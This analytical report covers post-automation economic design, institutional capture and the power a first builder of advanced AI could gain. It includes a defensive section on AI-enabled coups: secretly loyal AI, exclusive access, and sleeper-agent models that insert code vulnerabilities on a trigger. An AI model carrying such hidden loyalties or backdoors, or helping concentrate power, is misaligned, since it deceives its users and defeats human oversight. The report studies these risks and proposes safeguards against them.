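# Who designs the economic system after automation, and how to keep the first builder of advanced AI from capturing it

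## What is to be designed, and what capture means

Designing a post-automation economy means deciding who will own the machines that do a society's work, who will receive the income from them, and who may change those arrangements later. The problem belongs partly to public finance and partly to constitutional theory. It arises from the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In a post-automation economy, machines produce most output without human labour, so most income goes to the owners of capital (data centres, robots, factories, land, and shares in the companies that hold them). Whoever controls transformative AI first may also be strong enough to distort any system that other people design.

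At present the labour market settles most of the distribution without anyone deciding it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that each person has only one brain and cannot accumulate other people's. Income from work therefore spreads fairly widely, even in unequal countries. Capital has no such limit, and people can leave it to their heirs. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives Gini coefficients for the United States, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The figures are 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net worth.

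Governments also depend on wages. Taxes on employment supplied just over 67 per cent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent in the UK, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* If wages stop providing income to households and revenue to governments, somebody has to choose the institutions that will provide them instead, such as a share register, a tax code or a fund with a board.

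### The capital share, with an example

The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of assets, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers. According to Trammell, the capital share in the developed world has ranged between 20 and 40 per cent for most of its recorded history. The US labour share has fallen for decades, and The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the latest official figure as 53.0 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The record low is weak evidence about AI's effects, because GDN Online attributes the long decline to older causes such as globalisation and weaker unions.

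In an economy with a yearly income of 100 and a labour share of 60 per cent, workers receive 60 and owners 40. If AI then triples output to 300 while the labour share drops to 10 per cent, workers receive 30 and owners 270. Total wages halve, and capital income rises to 6.75 times its earlier level.

Who gains depends on who already owned the capital. Suppose 100 people live there and all earn the same wage. Ten own 80 per cent of the capital, forty own the other 20 per cent, and fifty own none.

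| Group | Total income, before | Total income, after | Per person, before | Per person, after | Share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten large owners | 38 | 219 | 3.80 | 21.90 | 38% → 73% |
| Forty small owners | 32 | 66 | 0.80 | 1.65 | 32% → 22% |
| Fifty without capital | 30 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 30% → 5% |

The small owners' dividends more than replace their lost wages, and their incomes double even as their share of the total shrinks. Half the population is better off and the other half has lost half its income, although nobody stole anything, the law didn't change, and everyone's holdings stayed the same.

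Total wages fall unless output grows by at least the ratio of the old labour share to the new one. Here that ratio is 60 to 10, so output would have had to rise sixfold to keep total wages from falling. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. In their extreme scenario, which is less drastic than the case above, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent and GDP ends up 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. Total labour income is then almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81 per cent higher. They attach no probability to any of the scenarios, and their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

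Economists dispute the premise. Trammell acknowledges that if people remain indispensable for some important goods, spending on AI eventually levels off and the labour share could even rise. In Growiec and colleagues' model, too, the capital share approaches 100 per cent only once AI can replace people in every essential task. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would currently raise average American wages while lowering the labour share. Even then, inequality grows because so few people own much capital. The halved wage bill in the example is therefore only one possibility, but a large fall in the labour share shifts income towards owners of capital whether or not wages rise.

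Compensation looks cheap on paper. Restoring the fifty people without capital to their old incomes would take 15 out of 300, or 5 per cent of output. Restoring their old *share* of income would take 75, or a quarter of output. Korinek and colleagues do the same calculation for office and professional workers in their extreme scenario and get about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. Everyone else would still be more than 20 per cent better off. With less productive AI and scarcer capital, compensation can take up 84 per cent of the gains. They find no precedent for transfers of that size in response to a new technology, and they say their framework does not address which institutions could bring about shared prosperity.

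### Five decisions

In this report, an economic system is a set of answers to five questions: who owns the AI and the machines, what the state taxes, who gets paid, who can change the rules, and who enforces them.

Ownership consists of cash-flow rights, the right to receive an asset's income, and control rights, the right to decide what is done with the asset. These rights are often separated. A non-voting share pays a dividend but gives its holder no vote, while a founder with a tenth of the shares and most of the votes controls the company. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main forms of redistribution by how much control they give citizens, from cash payments at the low end, through state-owned funds, to shares that people hold themselves. They concede that the ranking is rough, because a democratic fund voting as one large shareholder may steer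 companies better than millions of scattered holders could. The nationality of owners also matters. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, finds that in some countries that host AI without owning it, capital gradually passes to foreign owners, whom a wealth tax on residents cannot reach.

The choice of what to tax depends on the idea of rent, which is income above what was needed to bring a good or service into being, usually due to scarcity or market power. Say a company would build and run a data centre for a return of 8 a year, but earns 20 because its rivals cannot get the chips. The extra 12 is rent. The company would still build data centres if the government taxed part of the 12, but not if the tax cut into the 8. General taxes on capital fall on both. Dorrell reports an IMF model of the UK in which a 15 per cent tax on capital income destroyed more than twice as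 much income as it raised. Governments can also prevent rent from arising, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names competition policy as the tool for rents that come from market power.

A tax can also remain in place after its base has shrunk. Growiec and colleagues argue that AI software will become abundant and that income will shift to whatever stays scarce, which they expect to be chips and robots. If they are right, a tax on the use of AI models would raise substantial revenue at first and very little later.

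Deciding who gets paid means choosing between citizens, residents and displaced workers, and also choosing how the payment grows. The second choice can greatly change what the payment is worth. Suppose the economy grows by 15 per cent a year, about the rate Korinek and colleagues reach in 2030 in their extreme scenario, and the payment grows by 2 per cent. The payment loses half its value relative to average income in under six years, without anybody voting to cut it. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for this sort of lag.

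Those three decisions determine who receives what when a scheme begins. Whether it looks the same a decade later depends on who can amend it, how firmly the founders fixed its rules, and who enforces them: tax inspectors, auditors, judges, and whoever keeps the share register. Rules that are hard to change can also lock in a mistake. Proposals tend to cover payments in detail and enforcement only briefly.

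### Three forms of capture

An institution is captured when it comes to serve, by law or in practice, those it was meant to constrain or those who run it, at the expense of its intended beneficiaries. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, contrary to the view that it protects the public from them. The state can give firms things they cannot get on their own, such as subsidies, barriers to new competitors and fixed prices. Firms tend to win these favours because each has a great deal at stake, while any single voter loses too little to make finding out about them worthwhile.

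In Stigler's form of capture, the regulated party writes the rules. Imagine a parliament passes a levy on large data centres. Nobody in the ministry can define the taxable unit, so the three biggest AI companies lend it engineers to write the definition. Their definition exempts chips that a company designs for itself. All three companies use such chips, and none of their smaller rivals do.

Administrators can also divert the benefits. Imagine a citizens' fund that owns a fifth of the country's robot factories and earns 6 per cent a year. Its directors hire outside managers who charge 2 per cent of its assets each year, and the managers' firms give the directors well-paid posts when they retire. The fees are all set by contract, but they take a third of the citizens' return.

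In the remaining form, people receive the payments, but the payer uses them to secure obedience. A government might pay every adult a monthly income through a single app. After a week of protests, it could suspend payments in four districts for "identity checks" and resume them once the streets are quiet. Workers today can threaten to withhold their labour. In the Substack commentary *Who Owns the Automated Future?*, daveshap observes that a government providing most of a household's income can make the threat instead. People whose work has lost its value have little to threaten with in return.

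The distinction matters because evidence of each form appears in a different place. An auditor checking the accounts would have a fair chance of catching the fund's directors, but would find nothing wrong with the app and would never look at the definition of a taxable chip. One form can also lead to another. Dorrell warns that a state which pays its citizens from the surplus of a few technology companies may start to answer to those companies, and this could happen even while every payment goes out on time.

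Capture has to be distinguished from bad management and from lawful political change. If a fund's directors buy at the top of the market and lose 30 per cent, but gain nothing by it themselves, they have managed the money badly, and the remedy is to appoint better directors. Lawful political change is harder to separate from capture, because capture can itself take the form of a law. Suppose a party campaigns on halving the citizens' dividend to pay for hospitals, wins, and does it. People who liked the dividend have lost, but they had a vote and can reverse the decision at the next election. Now suppose the same cut passes after the fund's managers have paid for the winning campaign, and the bill also strips the legislature of the power to replace them. Even if the vote count is identical, the two cases differ in who gained and in whether the losers still have a way to undo the decision.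 Many real cases will fall in between, and reasonable people will classify them differently.

### The first builder

The first builder is the company, government or faction within either that first controls transformative AI. "Builder" is slightly misleading because control is what matters. A state that seized a finished system from the company that made it would qualify. So might a head of state who directs a national programme without effective oversight, a chief executive who can overrule the board, or a dozen engineers with access that nobody else can revoke. A rule addressed to "the company" binds those who lawfully run it, but does much less to restrain a small group that has stopped taking their instructions.

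In the invented examples, the firm that drafts the tax, the managers who skim the fund and the ministry that runs the app are separate parties, each with some reason to expose the others. A first builder could fill all three roles. It would be the largest taxpayer and the only organization that understands the tax base. It might also supply the software that administers the fund, and the payments would come out of its profits.

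### A task that belongs to nobody

No one has been given the job of designing this system. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, were still urging policymakers in an open letter to prioritize research into AI's economic effects and put up guardrails, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

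Organizations with no public mandate are already proposing and debating designs for the economic system after automation. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes an Economic Policy Framework from Anthropic, built around three levels of unemployment. It also describes the reception of "Plan A", a scheme from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, states would auction permits to build computing capacity and robots and pay out the proceeds as a citizen's dividend. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind thought the plan's central control too heavy-handed and doubted that permits could fund the welfare state. Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI praised it as the most accelerationist plan yet spelled out in detail. Anthropic writes in its own policy paper that the central challenge is making sure the gains are widely shared. That may well be sincere, but the company is also a candidate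 for first builder and is proposing rules for income it hopes to earn.

Meanwhile, decisions made for other reasons are settling these questions. Dorrell, citing Acemoglu, reports that US taxes add around 25 per cent to the cost of labour and about 5 per cent to the cost of software and equipment. This gap rewards firms for automating, whether or not Congress intended it to. Companies stay private for secrecy and convenience, and by Trammell's figures private firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, which keeps ordinary savers out of many of the AI companies whose value is rising fastest. The debate over basic income can have a similar effect. LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution* argues that technology leaders who champion it present displacement as inevitable and leave the state to absorb the cost, while ownership of the technology, the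 production and the data stays concentrated. Even if the charge of deception in that argument is wrong, a legislature could spend years debating the size of the monthly payment without ever discussing who owns the technology.

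## How much power the first builder could gain

The designer of an economic system needs to estimate how powerful the first builder could become, because the system has to withstand whoever is strongest when it takes effect. The builder could gain power through profit, if customers have no alternative, or through political influence, which depends on its size and how badly a government needs it. If it commanded AI systems that do the work of officials and soldiers, it might need neither money nor influence. The evidence on profit is fairly good, the evidence on influence is thin, and the case for power through command of AI systems is mostly theoretical.

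### How long leads last now

Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

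Those figures track models rather than companies, so they include cases where a company overtakes its own model. In Epoch's table of scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro replaced OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at the top in April 2026. The scores are also imprecise. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0, but the uncertainty range around each is more than ten points wide. Companies therefore displace each other less often than the count of 17 suggests, and some of the changes may be noise.

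A second measure is how far the free alternatives lag behind. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag varies by test, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a benchmark for assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

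All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Epoch's table lists one unreleased system from Google DeepMind, without a score. If a company used its best model only internally for half a year, the index would not reflect that model's capabilities during that time.

### Profit from market power

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. High fixed costs and low running costs make a natural monopoly more likely, and AI appears to have both, since training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) described parts of the AI supply chain as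 already monopolistic or oligopolistic.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that a fixed cost deters rivals only when it is large relative to the market. They cite a guess that training GPT-5 cost about $1 billion, and they put the cost of answering users' queries closer to $5 billion a year. OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 was more than $13 billion. On those numbers, a competitor could hope to recover the cost of entry.

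Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that rivals can stay close behind the leader while spending much less, which they call fast following. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so a rival who waits two years pays an eighth of the price. Doubling a model's performance also takes several orders of magnitude more computation, so a firm that spends far less than the leader ends up only slightly behind. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its much better V3 model in late 2024 for just over $5 million. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 also leaves out research, and that later imitators need not repeat it.

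Goldstein and Salib also doubt that AI will follow social media, where each additional user makes the service more valuable to the rest. The older worry was that a popular model would collect more data from its users, improve, and attract still more users. But since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Well-built practice problems now matter more than a large collection of user conversations. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again if models have to learn physical trades by directing people on the job.

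Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag supports their case, since they assumed about six months. But catching up quickly depends on conditions that a leader or a government can change. Followers need chips, and they learn much from published methods and from models they can query. A leader that stopped publishing and kept its best model in-house would be harder to catch.

How much profit would a competitive AI industry make? Goldstein and Salib sketch one possible future, in which the world economy grows by 10 per cent a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045, about six times today's. Four AI companies have revenue of $10 trillion each, and competition holds their margins to 1 per cent, roughly what American grocery stores earn. Each makes $100 billion a year, much as the most profitable technology companies do now. The arithmetic behind the estimate is short:

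profit as a share of world output = the leading firms' share of sales × their profit margin

In the sketch, the firms sell 6 per cent of world output at a 1 per cent profit margin, so their profit is 0.06 per cent of world output. Raising the margin to 30 per cent increases that to 1.8 per cent. If the same firms then sold 60 per cent of everything, their profit would be 18 per cent of world output, three hundred times the original figure. Neither the firms' future share of sales nor their margin is known, and anyone who proposes a tax on AI profits ought to say which values they used to forecast the revenue.

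Historical evidence supports the low end of the range. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that American businesses outside farming captured about 2.2 per cent of the value of the new technology they introduced between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and consumers received nearly all the benefit.

Nordhaus measured an average across a whole economy, and some innovators did far better, so the first builder of advanced AI could capture a larger share. In the 2045 sketch, world output is $562 trillion a year higher than today, and even 2.2 per cent of that increase is about $12 trillion, several times the current yearly profit of all the large technology companies combined. That sum would pose a special danger if it went to one firm rather than thousands.

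The profit may also go to companies other than the makers of models. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated, and accept that a company with market power there could absorb the surplus. LPE Project describes how a cloud firm that also sells its own models could favour them over competitors' models running on the same machines. A levy on "AI companies" could therefore miss the profit entirely if it goes to a chip designer or data centre owner.

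### Political influence

A company with thin profit margins can still have great political power. Goldstein and Salib describe the companies in their sketch as immensely powerful despite their modest profits, and a simple calculation supports this. A firm with revenue of $10 trillion that spent a thousandth of it on politics would spend $10 billion a year, a tenth of its profit. Over a two-year election cycle it would spend $20 billion, more than the roughly $16 billion that OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, projected for all the 2024 federal elections. If campaign spending grew with the economy, $20 billion would be about a fifth of the total, which is still a large share for a single donor.

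Money is only part of the first builder's influence, and perhaps the smaller part. A tax office or hospital system that runs on one company's models cannot easily oppose that company. A rough test is how long each public service could continue if the supplier withdrew, and how long it would need to switch to another. If a service could continue for two days but would need eighteen months to switch, the supplier has a strong bargaining position in any negotiation, including one about its own taxes. The builder's expertise also gives it influence, because a legislature that cannot check the builder's claims about its own technology has to take them on trust.

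Goldstein and Salib report that some scholars want early regulation even while competition is lively, partly because a government that waits will face opposition from a company that has since consolidated its position. Goldstein and Salib themselves would do nothing for now, because temporary profits reward the firms that push the technology forward and price controls would weaken that incentive. Their case is persuasive for prices and quality, which competition law usually protects. It applies less well to political influence, since four fiercely competing companies can still lobby together against a tax that all four would pay.

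### What could make a lead grow

The same lead in months gives a builder a larger advantage when capability doubles faster. If capability doubles every D months, a builder L months ahead has 2^(L/D) times the capability of its follower. The table applies this formula to the gaps Epoch measured.

| Length of the lead | Capability doubles every four months | Capability doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
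| Seven weeks (median stay at the top) | 1.3 times | 11 times |
| Four months (open models' lag) | 2 times | about 400 times |
| Seven months (Chinese models' lag) | 3.4 times | about 38,000 times |

At the slower pace, a follower four months behind has half the leader's capability, and the two could plausibly check each other. At the faster pace, the same follower may be too weak to check the leader. The larger numbers call for some scepticism, because scoring 400 times higher on a test or doing 400 times as much work does not give the leader 400 times as much political power, and the supply of chips and electricity would soon limit such growth. The follower would reach those limits four months after the leader, unless someone stopped it first. A short period of extreme advantage is therefore dangerous only if the leader can use it to prevent anyone from catching up.

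Faster growth might come from AI doing AI research. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that once AI surpasses human experts at such research, the leading project could improve its algorithms much faster than its rivals and gain a huge advantage. If only the leader has crossed that threshold, its lead measured in time also grows. For example, a builder that starts with twice its rival's capability and doubles every two weeks, while the rival still doubles every four months, has more than a hundred times the rival's capability after three months.

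In such a loop, better AI adds research labour, which speeds up progress. But the easy discoveries run out, so each further doubling requires more work than the last. The loop accelerates if the first effect is larger and fades if the second is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every doubling of capability makes research 60 per cent faster and the next doubling 40 per cent harder. Each doubling then takes 1.4/1.6, or 87.5 per cent, of the time the previous one took. Starting from four months, the doubling time falls to 3.5 months, then to about 3.1, and reaches about two weeks after sixteen doublings, which take a little over two years in total. If the next doubling is 80 per cent harder instead, the doubling time lengthens from four months to 4.5 and then to about 5.1. A modest change in one assumption can therefore turn explosive progress into a slowdown. The need for computing power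 to run experiments also limits how much each doubling speeds up research, because additional AI researchers are of little use while they wait for machines.

Computing power can widen a lead even when rivals have equally good models. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy used computation as efficiently as a human brain. Goldstein and Salib's imitator can reproduce the model cheaply, but not the data centres. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it would have a tenth of the leader's workforce. A designer should therefore record who owns or controls the large computing sites, as well as leaderboard scores.

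Restricted release also lengthens a lead in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities autonomously. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partners in the company's Project Glasswing had already been using it to find and fix faults before the public release. In June, 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos.

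Giving defenders a head start is a sensible use of restricted access, and if the model did cause the rise in disclosures, it made many systems safer. But the company chose which partners got access. A capability that helps a bank find its weak points would also help an attacker find them, so a builder that releases such a model selectively also decides who goes without protection and for how long.

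### AI in place of officials and soldiers

Even dictators have always relied on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's report concerns the point at which AI could replace all these people and so remove their power to refuse. It names three risk factors, all of which depend on AI well beyond the systems that existed when the report appeared in April 2025.

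*Singular loyalty* means that an AI workforce obeys one person or a small group. Forethought acknowledges that this is unlikely to happen by default, because laws and public scrutiny discourage it. Its examples are cases in which these safeguards fail without anyone planning a coup. An armed service in a hurry, for instance, might train its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. One measure of the risk is therefore what an official system does when its superior's orders conflict with the law, and who can change that behavior. Another is the number of posts in a ministry or an army unit where a person could still stop an unlawful order. Singular loyalty remains a weak factor while people fill most of those posts. Automation could even help, since some soldiers have carried out unlawful orders that a well-designed machine would refuse, but that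 depends entirely on who writes and maintains the design.

*Secret loyalty* means that an AI system appears to serve its users while covertly advancing someone else's interests. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the most likely source, because they could have one generation of AI pass the allegiance on to the next. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents" that wrote sound code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but no one has shown a model that keeps a political allegiance for years and passes it on to its successors. Even so, an audit that finds nothing gives only limited reassurance, particularly if the builder's technology is far ahead of the auditor's. Of the three factors, secret loyalty has the least evidence and would be the hardest to notice.

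*Exclusive access* means that only a few people can use the most powerful capabilities, such as strategic planning or offensive cyber operations. There is better evidence for this. A handful of organizations develop frontier AI, and the restricted release of Mythos Preview shows that a company can limit an important capability to a chosen group. That group included outside organizations, which is much safer than a group of three executives. A designer would want to know how long the best internal model stays internal, how many people can use it without its usual restrictions, and whether anyone independent of them sees the records.

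The factors reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to superhuman research ability would find it easier to create hidden loyalties that others could not detect. Forethought rates the danger as considerably higher when one project is far ahead, but still serious when several are level, because executives or officials could abuse their position in either case. A sceptic can fairly object that the whole sequence requires superhuman AI, its wide deployment in armed forces or government, and rivals, courts and colleagues who all fail to react in time. Each condition lowers the probability, but the conditions are not independent, since a large enough lead in AI would make rivals, courts and colleagues more likely to react too late.

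Nobody has a reliable estimate of the overall risk. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the following five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. They put the centralization of power among the five most severe risks and, even assuming practical countermeasures, gave it a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

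The survey defined "catastrophic" broadly, as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or damage to institutions on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. The researchers describe the figures as summaries of belief and warn that these thresholds may not be equivalent. The survey therefore justifies taking the risk seriously at the design stage, but the 10 per cent should not be used as the probability of a coup in a cost-benefit calculation.

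### Safeguards, and what laboratories have adopted

Forethought proposes that AI developers set rules requiring their models to follow the law and refuse to assist coups or insert hidden loyalties into other models. Independent groups would test whether the models follow these rules, and auditors would examine the models, their training data and their training code. Security would have to protect against senior executives as well as outside thieves, which is unusual because security staff at most companies report to those executives. Developers would also share information about their models' capabilities and give several independent parties access to those capabilities.

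The report recommends that governments write these measures into procurement terms and law, and build technical expertise in the executive and the legislature. Government AI should not serve partisan interests. Armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person should direct enough military AI to carry out a coup. The report also advises against a single national AI project unless other risks make it necessary.

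Some of these safeguards are weaker than they sound. Having three suppliers provides little protection if all three build on the same model, because a hidden loyalty in that model would affect them all. Sharing powerful capabilities also adds risk, since each additional party with access to a cyberattack tool might misuse or lose it. One way to share control while limiting that risk is to let outsiders observe and test a system, but reserve full use for a smaller number of parties who answer to different authorities. For example, a parliamentary auditor could learn who has a cyberattack tool without being able to use it.

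Laboratories have gone furthest in publishing rules for how their models behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, tells them to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. The questions it gives them for judging legitimacy include whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold that person to account, and whether the action relies on concealment. The reasoning resembles Forethought's argument that seizing power used to require many people's cooperation, and that models that refuse to help can replace some of the restraint those people provided. By late 2025, OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ruled out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes.

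A published rule is useful because it lets outsiders compare a model's conduct with the company's promise, but only testing can show whether the model follows the rule under pressure. The company can also still rewrite the document or train a version without the restriction. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and leaves room for specialised models that do not fully fit it. The people best placed to abuse exclusive access would be using internal or specialised versions, which such a document may not cover. Corporate law, rather than any rule for models, determines how far a company's charter could bind its own leaders.

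Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but still expects safeguards to help. A leader could not remove some of them alone, such as government oversight or contract terms enforced by technical means. Others would be harder to remove if they worked efficiently and their supporters had made a convincing case for them. Some leaders might never consider taking power unless an easy opportunity arose. This reasoning is plausible, and it suggests giving more weight to safeguards that depend on a second institution than to those the builder can switch off alone. Adopting safeguards early also matters, particularly if a leader who seized power could make that control permanent.

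### When the state overrules the builder

The government could be a danger as well as a remedy for the company's power. In 2026 a US directive suspended access to two Anthropic models, so the company did not have the final say over who could use the models it had built.

This is reassuring for someone who fears corporate power, because it shows that a state can still act against a leading AI company. But a government that wanted the technology for itself could use the same authority. An official who cut off public access while the armed forces or the president's office kept theirs would create the exclusive access that Forethought warns about, without building anything. Forethought lists heads of state as likely culprits alongside the leaders of AI projects. By taking control this way, the state would in effect become the first builder, and the taxes and ownership rules meant to prevent capture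 would target the wrong party.

Estimates of the first builder's power therefore have to include whoever can give the builder orders. The effect of a power to suspend a model depends on who may use it, on what stated grounds and for how long, whether a court can review the decision quickly, and whether the suspension applies to the government's own use. A suspension order is a safety measure if it is time-limited, can be overturned by a court and also binds the ministries, but an open-ended, secret order that exempts the executive gives the executive control of the technology, even if that was not the intent.

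## Why transfers could stop when labour loses its value

A government that pays every citizen out of the profits of automation could later stop. The argument that it would stop has three premises: rulers share wealth because they need the population as workers, taxpayers and soldiers; automation ends that need; and nothing else is strong enough to make rulers keep paying. If all three hold, rulers would lose their reason to keep a promise of lifelong transfers at about the time people come to depend on the money.

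Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Rulers might share wealth from conviction or to win elections, in which case their need for people was never the main reason. Automation might reach offices and factories long before it reaches the army, so rulers would still need soldiers. Or institutions that developed while rulers needed people might outlast that need. Most of the disagreement is about this last possibility.

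The argument is that transfers face a commitment problem, in which a promise fails to persuade because the party making it could later gain by breaking it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining its economics prize for Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, names this problem as a reason why harmful institutions often persist. A ruler might gladly give up a harmful monopoly in return for a pension, but whoever governed next could cancel the pension, so the ruler keeps the monopoly. After automation, the powerful would be the ones promising transfers, and the population would have to decide whether to believe them.

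### Why elites gave away the vote

Britain's ruling class widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and most Western countries did something similar in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Taxes then rose, in Britain from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites gave power to people who wanted to tax them because they feared revolution and could not prevent it with transfers alone. Everybody knew that transfers paid during a crisis would end when the crisis passed. The vote let poorer people set taxes even when there was no threat of revolution.

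What follows is a simplified version of their model. Let *T* be the transfer that the elite makes in a year when revolt threatens, and *q* the chance of such a threat in any later year. The discount factor *d* measures patience: if *d* is 0.9, a payment due next year counts for nine tenths of the same payment today. *R* is the value of revolting, over and above what people would earn if they stayed at home. The elite pays only when threatened, so the transfers are worth

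T + dqT + d²qT + … = T + dqT/(1 − d)

If that sum is below *R*, transfers alone are too little to prevent a revolt.

If T = 10, q = 0.25, d = 0.9 and R = 50, the crisis payment is worth 10 and the uncertain later payments are worth 22.5. The total of 32.5 is less than the 50 people would get from a revolution, so they revolt. They would accept a payment of 10 every year, which would be worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100. The elite cannot credibly promise that, but it can give them the vote, and a poor majority will then set the tax every year. The elite ends up paying more than it would with occasional transfers, but it keeps much more than it would after a revolution.

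When people can threaten revolt more often, transfers can be enough without the vote. With the same numbers, transfers alone reach 50 once *q* rises to about 0.44, because people who can threaten revolt nearly every other year can count on most of the payments. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why the government of nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state while keeping real power away from parliament. Lasting organization made the transfers believable, while people who could revolt only once in a generation had more reason to demand the vote.

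The full model has a tax rate, a limit on how far the elite can raise it before people move their capital out of reach, and a revolution that always succeeds but destroys part of what it seizes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the original paper, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on their correction of the original paper's main proposition. The sum above uses only the value of the payments, so readers can check it without settling that dispute.

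Historical evidence suggests that rulers concede democratic reforms when they fear revolt. Riots and mass protest preceded the British reforms, and Sweden's Conservatives gave way on full democracy in November 1918, with Germany in revolt and workers protesting at home. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany came before democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Foreign revolutions are useful evidence because a country's own reform movement did not cause them, but they may have led to reform by inspiring people at home rather than by frightening their rulers.

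Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations: changing values, competition between parties, and pressure from the middle class. They accept that changed values largely explain votes for women in Britain, which had little effect on redistribution between rich and poor. They reject that explanation for poorer men's votes because of the timing. Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Swedish and German elites held out for decades after the British and French had given way. Osborne (2024), a comment on their paper, argues that they misinterpret the statements of Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, and make errors in presenting the evidence.

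The link between having a vote and receiving transfers is also looser than the model suggests. Aidt's *Democratization and the Size of Government* finds that wider voting went with higher public spending per person in Western Europe from 1820 to 1913. As voting widened, revenue per person first fell and then rose, though further tests suggested that this pattern may not be causal. Results also differed a good deal between countries.

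### The same sum after automation

Now suppose automation cuts the value of revolt from 50 to 5 and the other numbers stay the same. The elite then needs to offer far less than transfers worth 32.5. It could cut the crisis payment from 10 to about 1.5, pay it in one year out of four, and still leave nobody better off revolting. That averages less than 0.4 a year, compared with 10 under democracy. The elite would therefore have no reason to extend the vote.

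*R* could fall this far if automated police and surveillance made a revolt much less likely to succeed. For example, an even chance of winning something worth 100 gives the original 50, and a 5 per cent chance gives 5. But automation also raises *R* when people lose their wages, because *R* counts only what they would gain over staying at home, and they now have less to lose by revolting. A successful revolt may also win more because the economy is richer, although a richer elite can also afford larger transfers.

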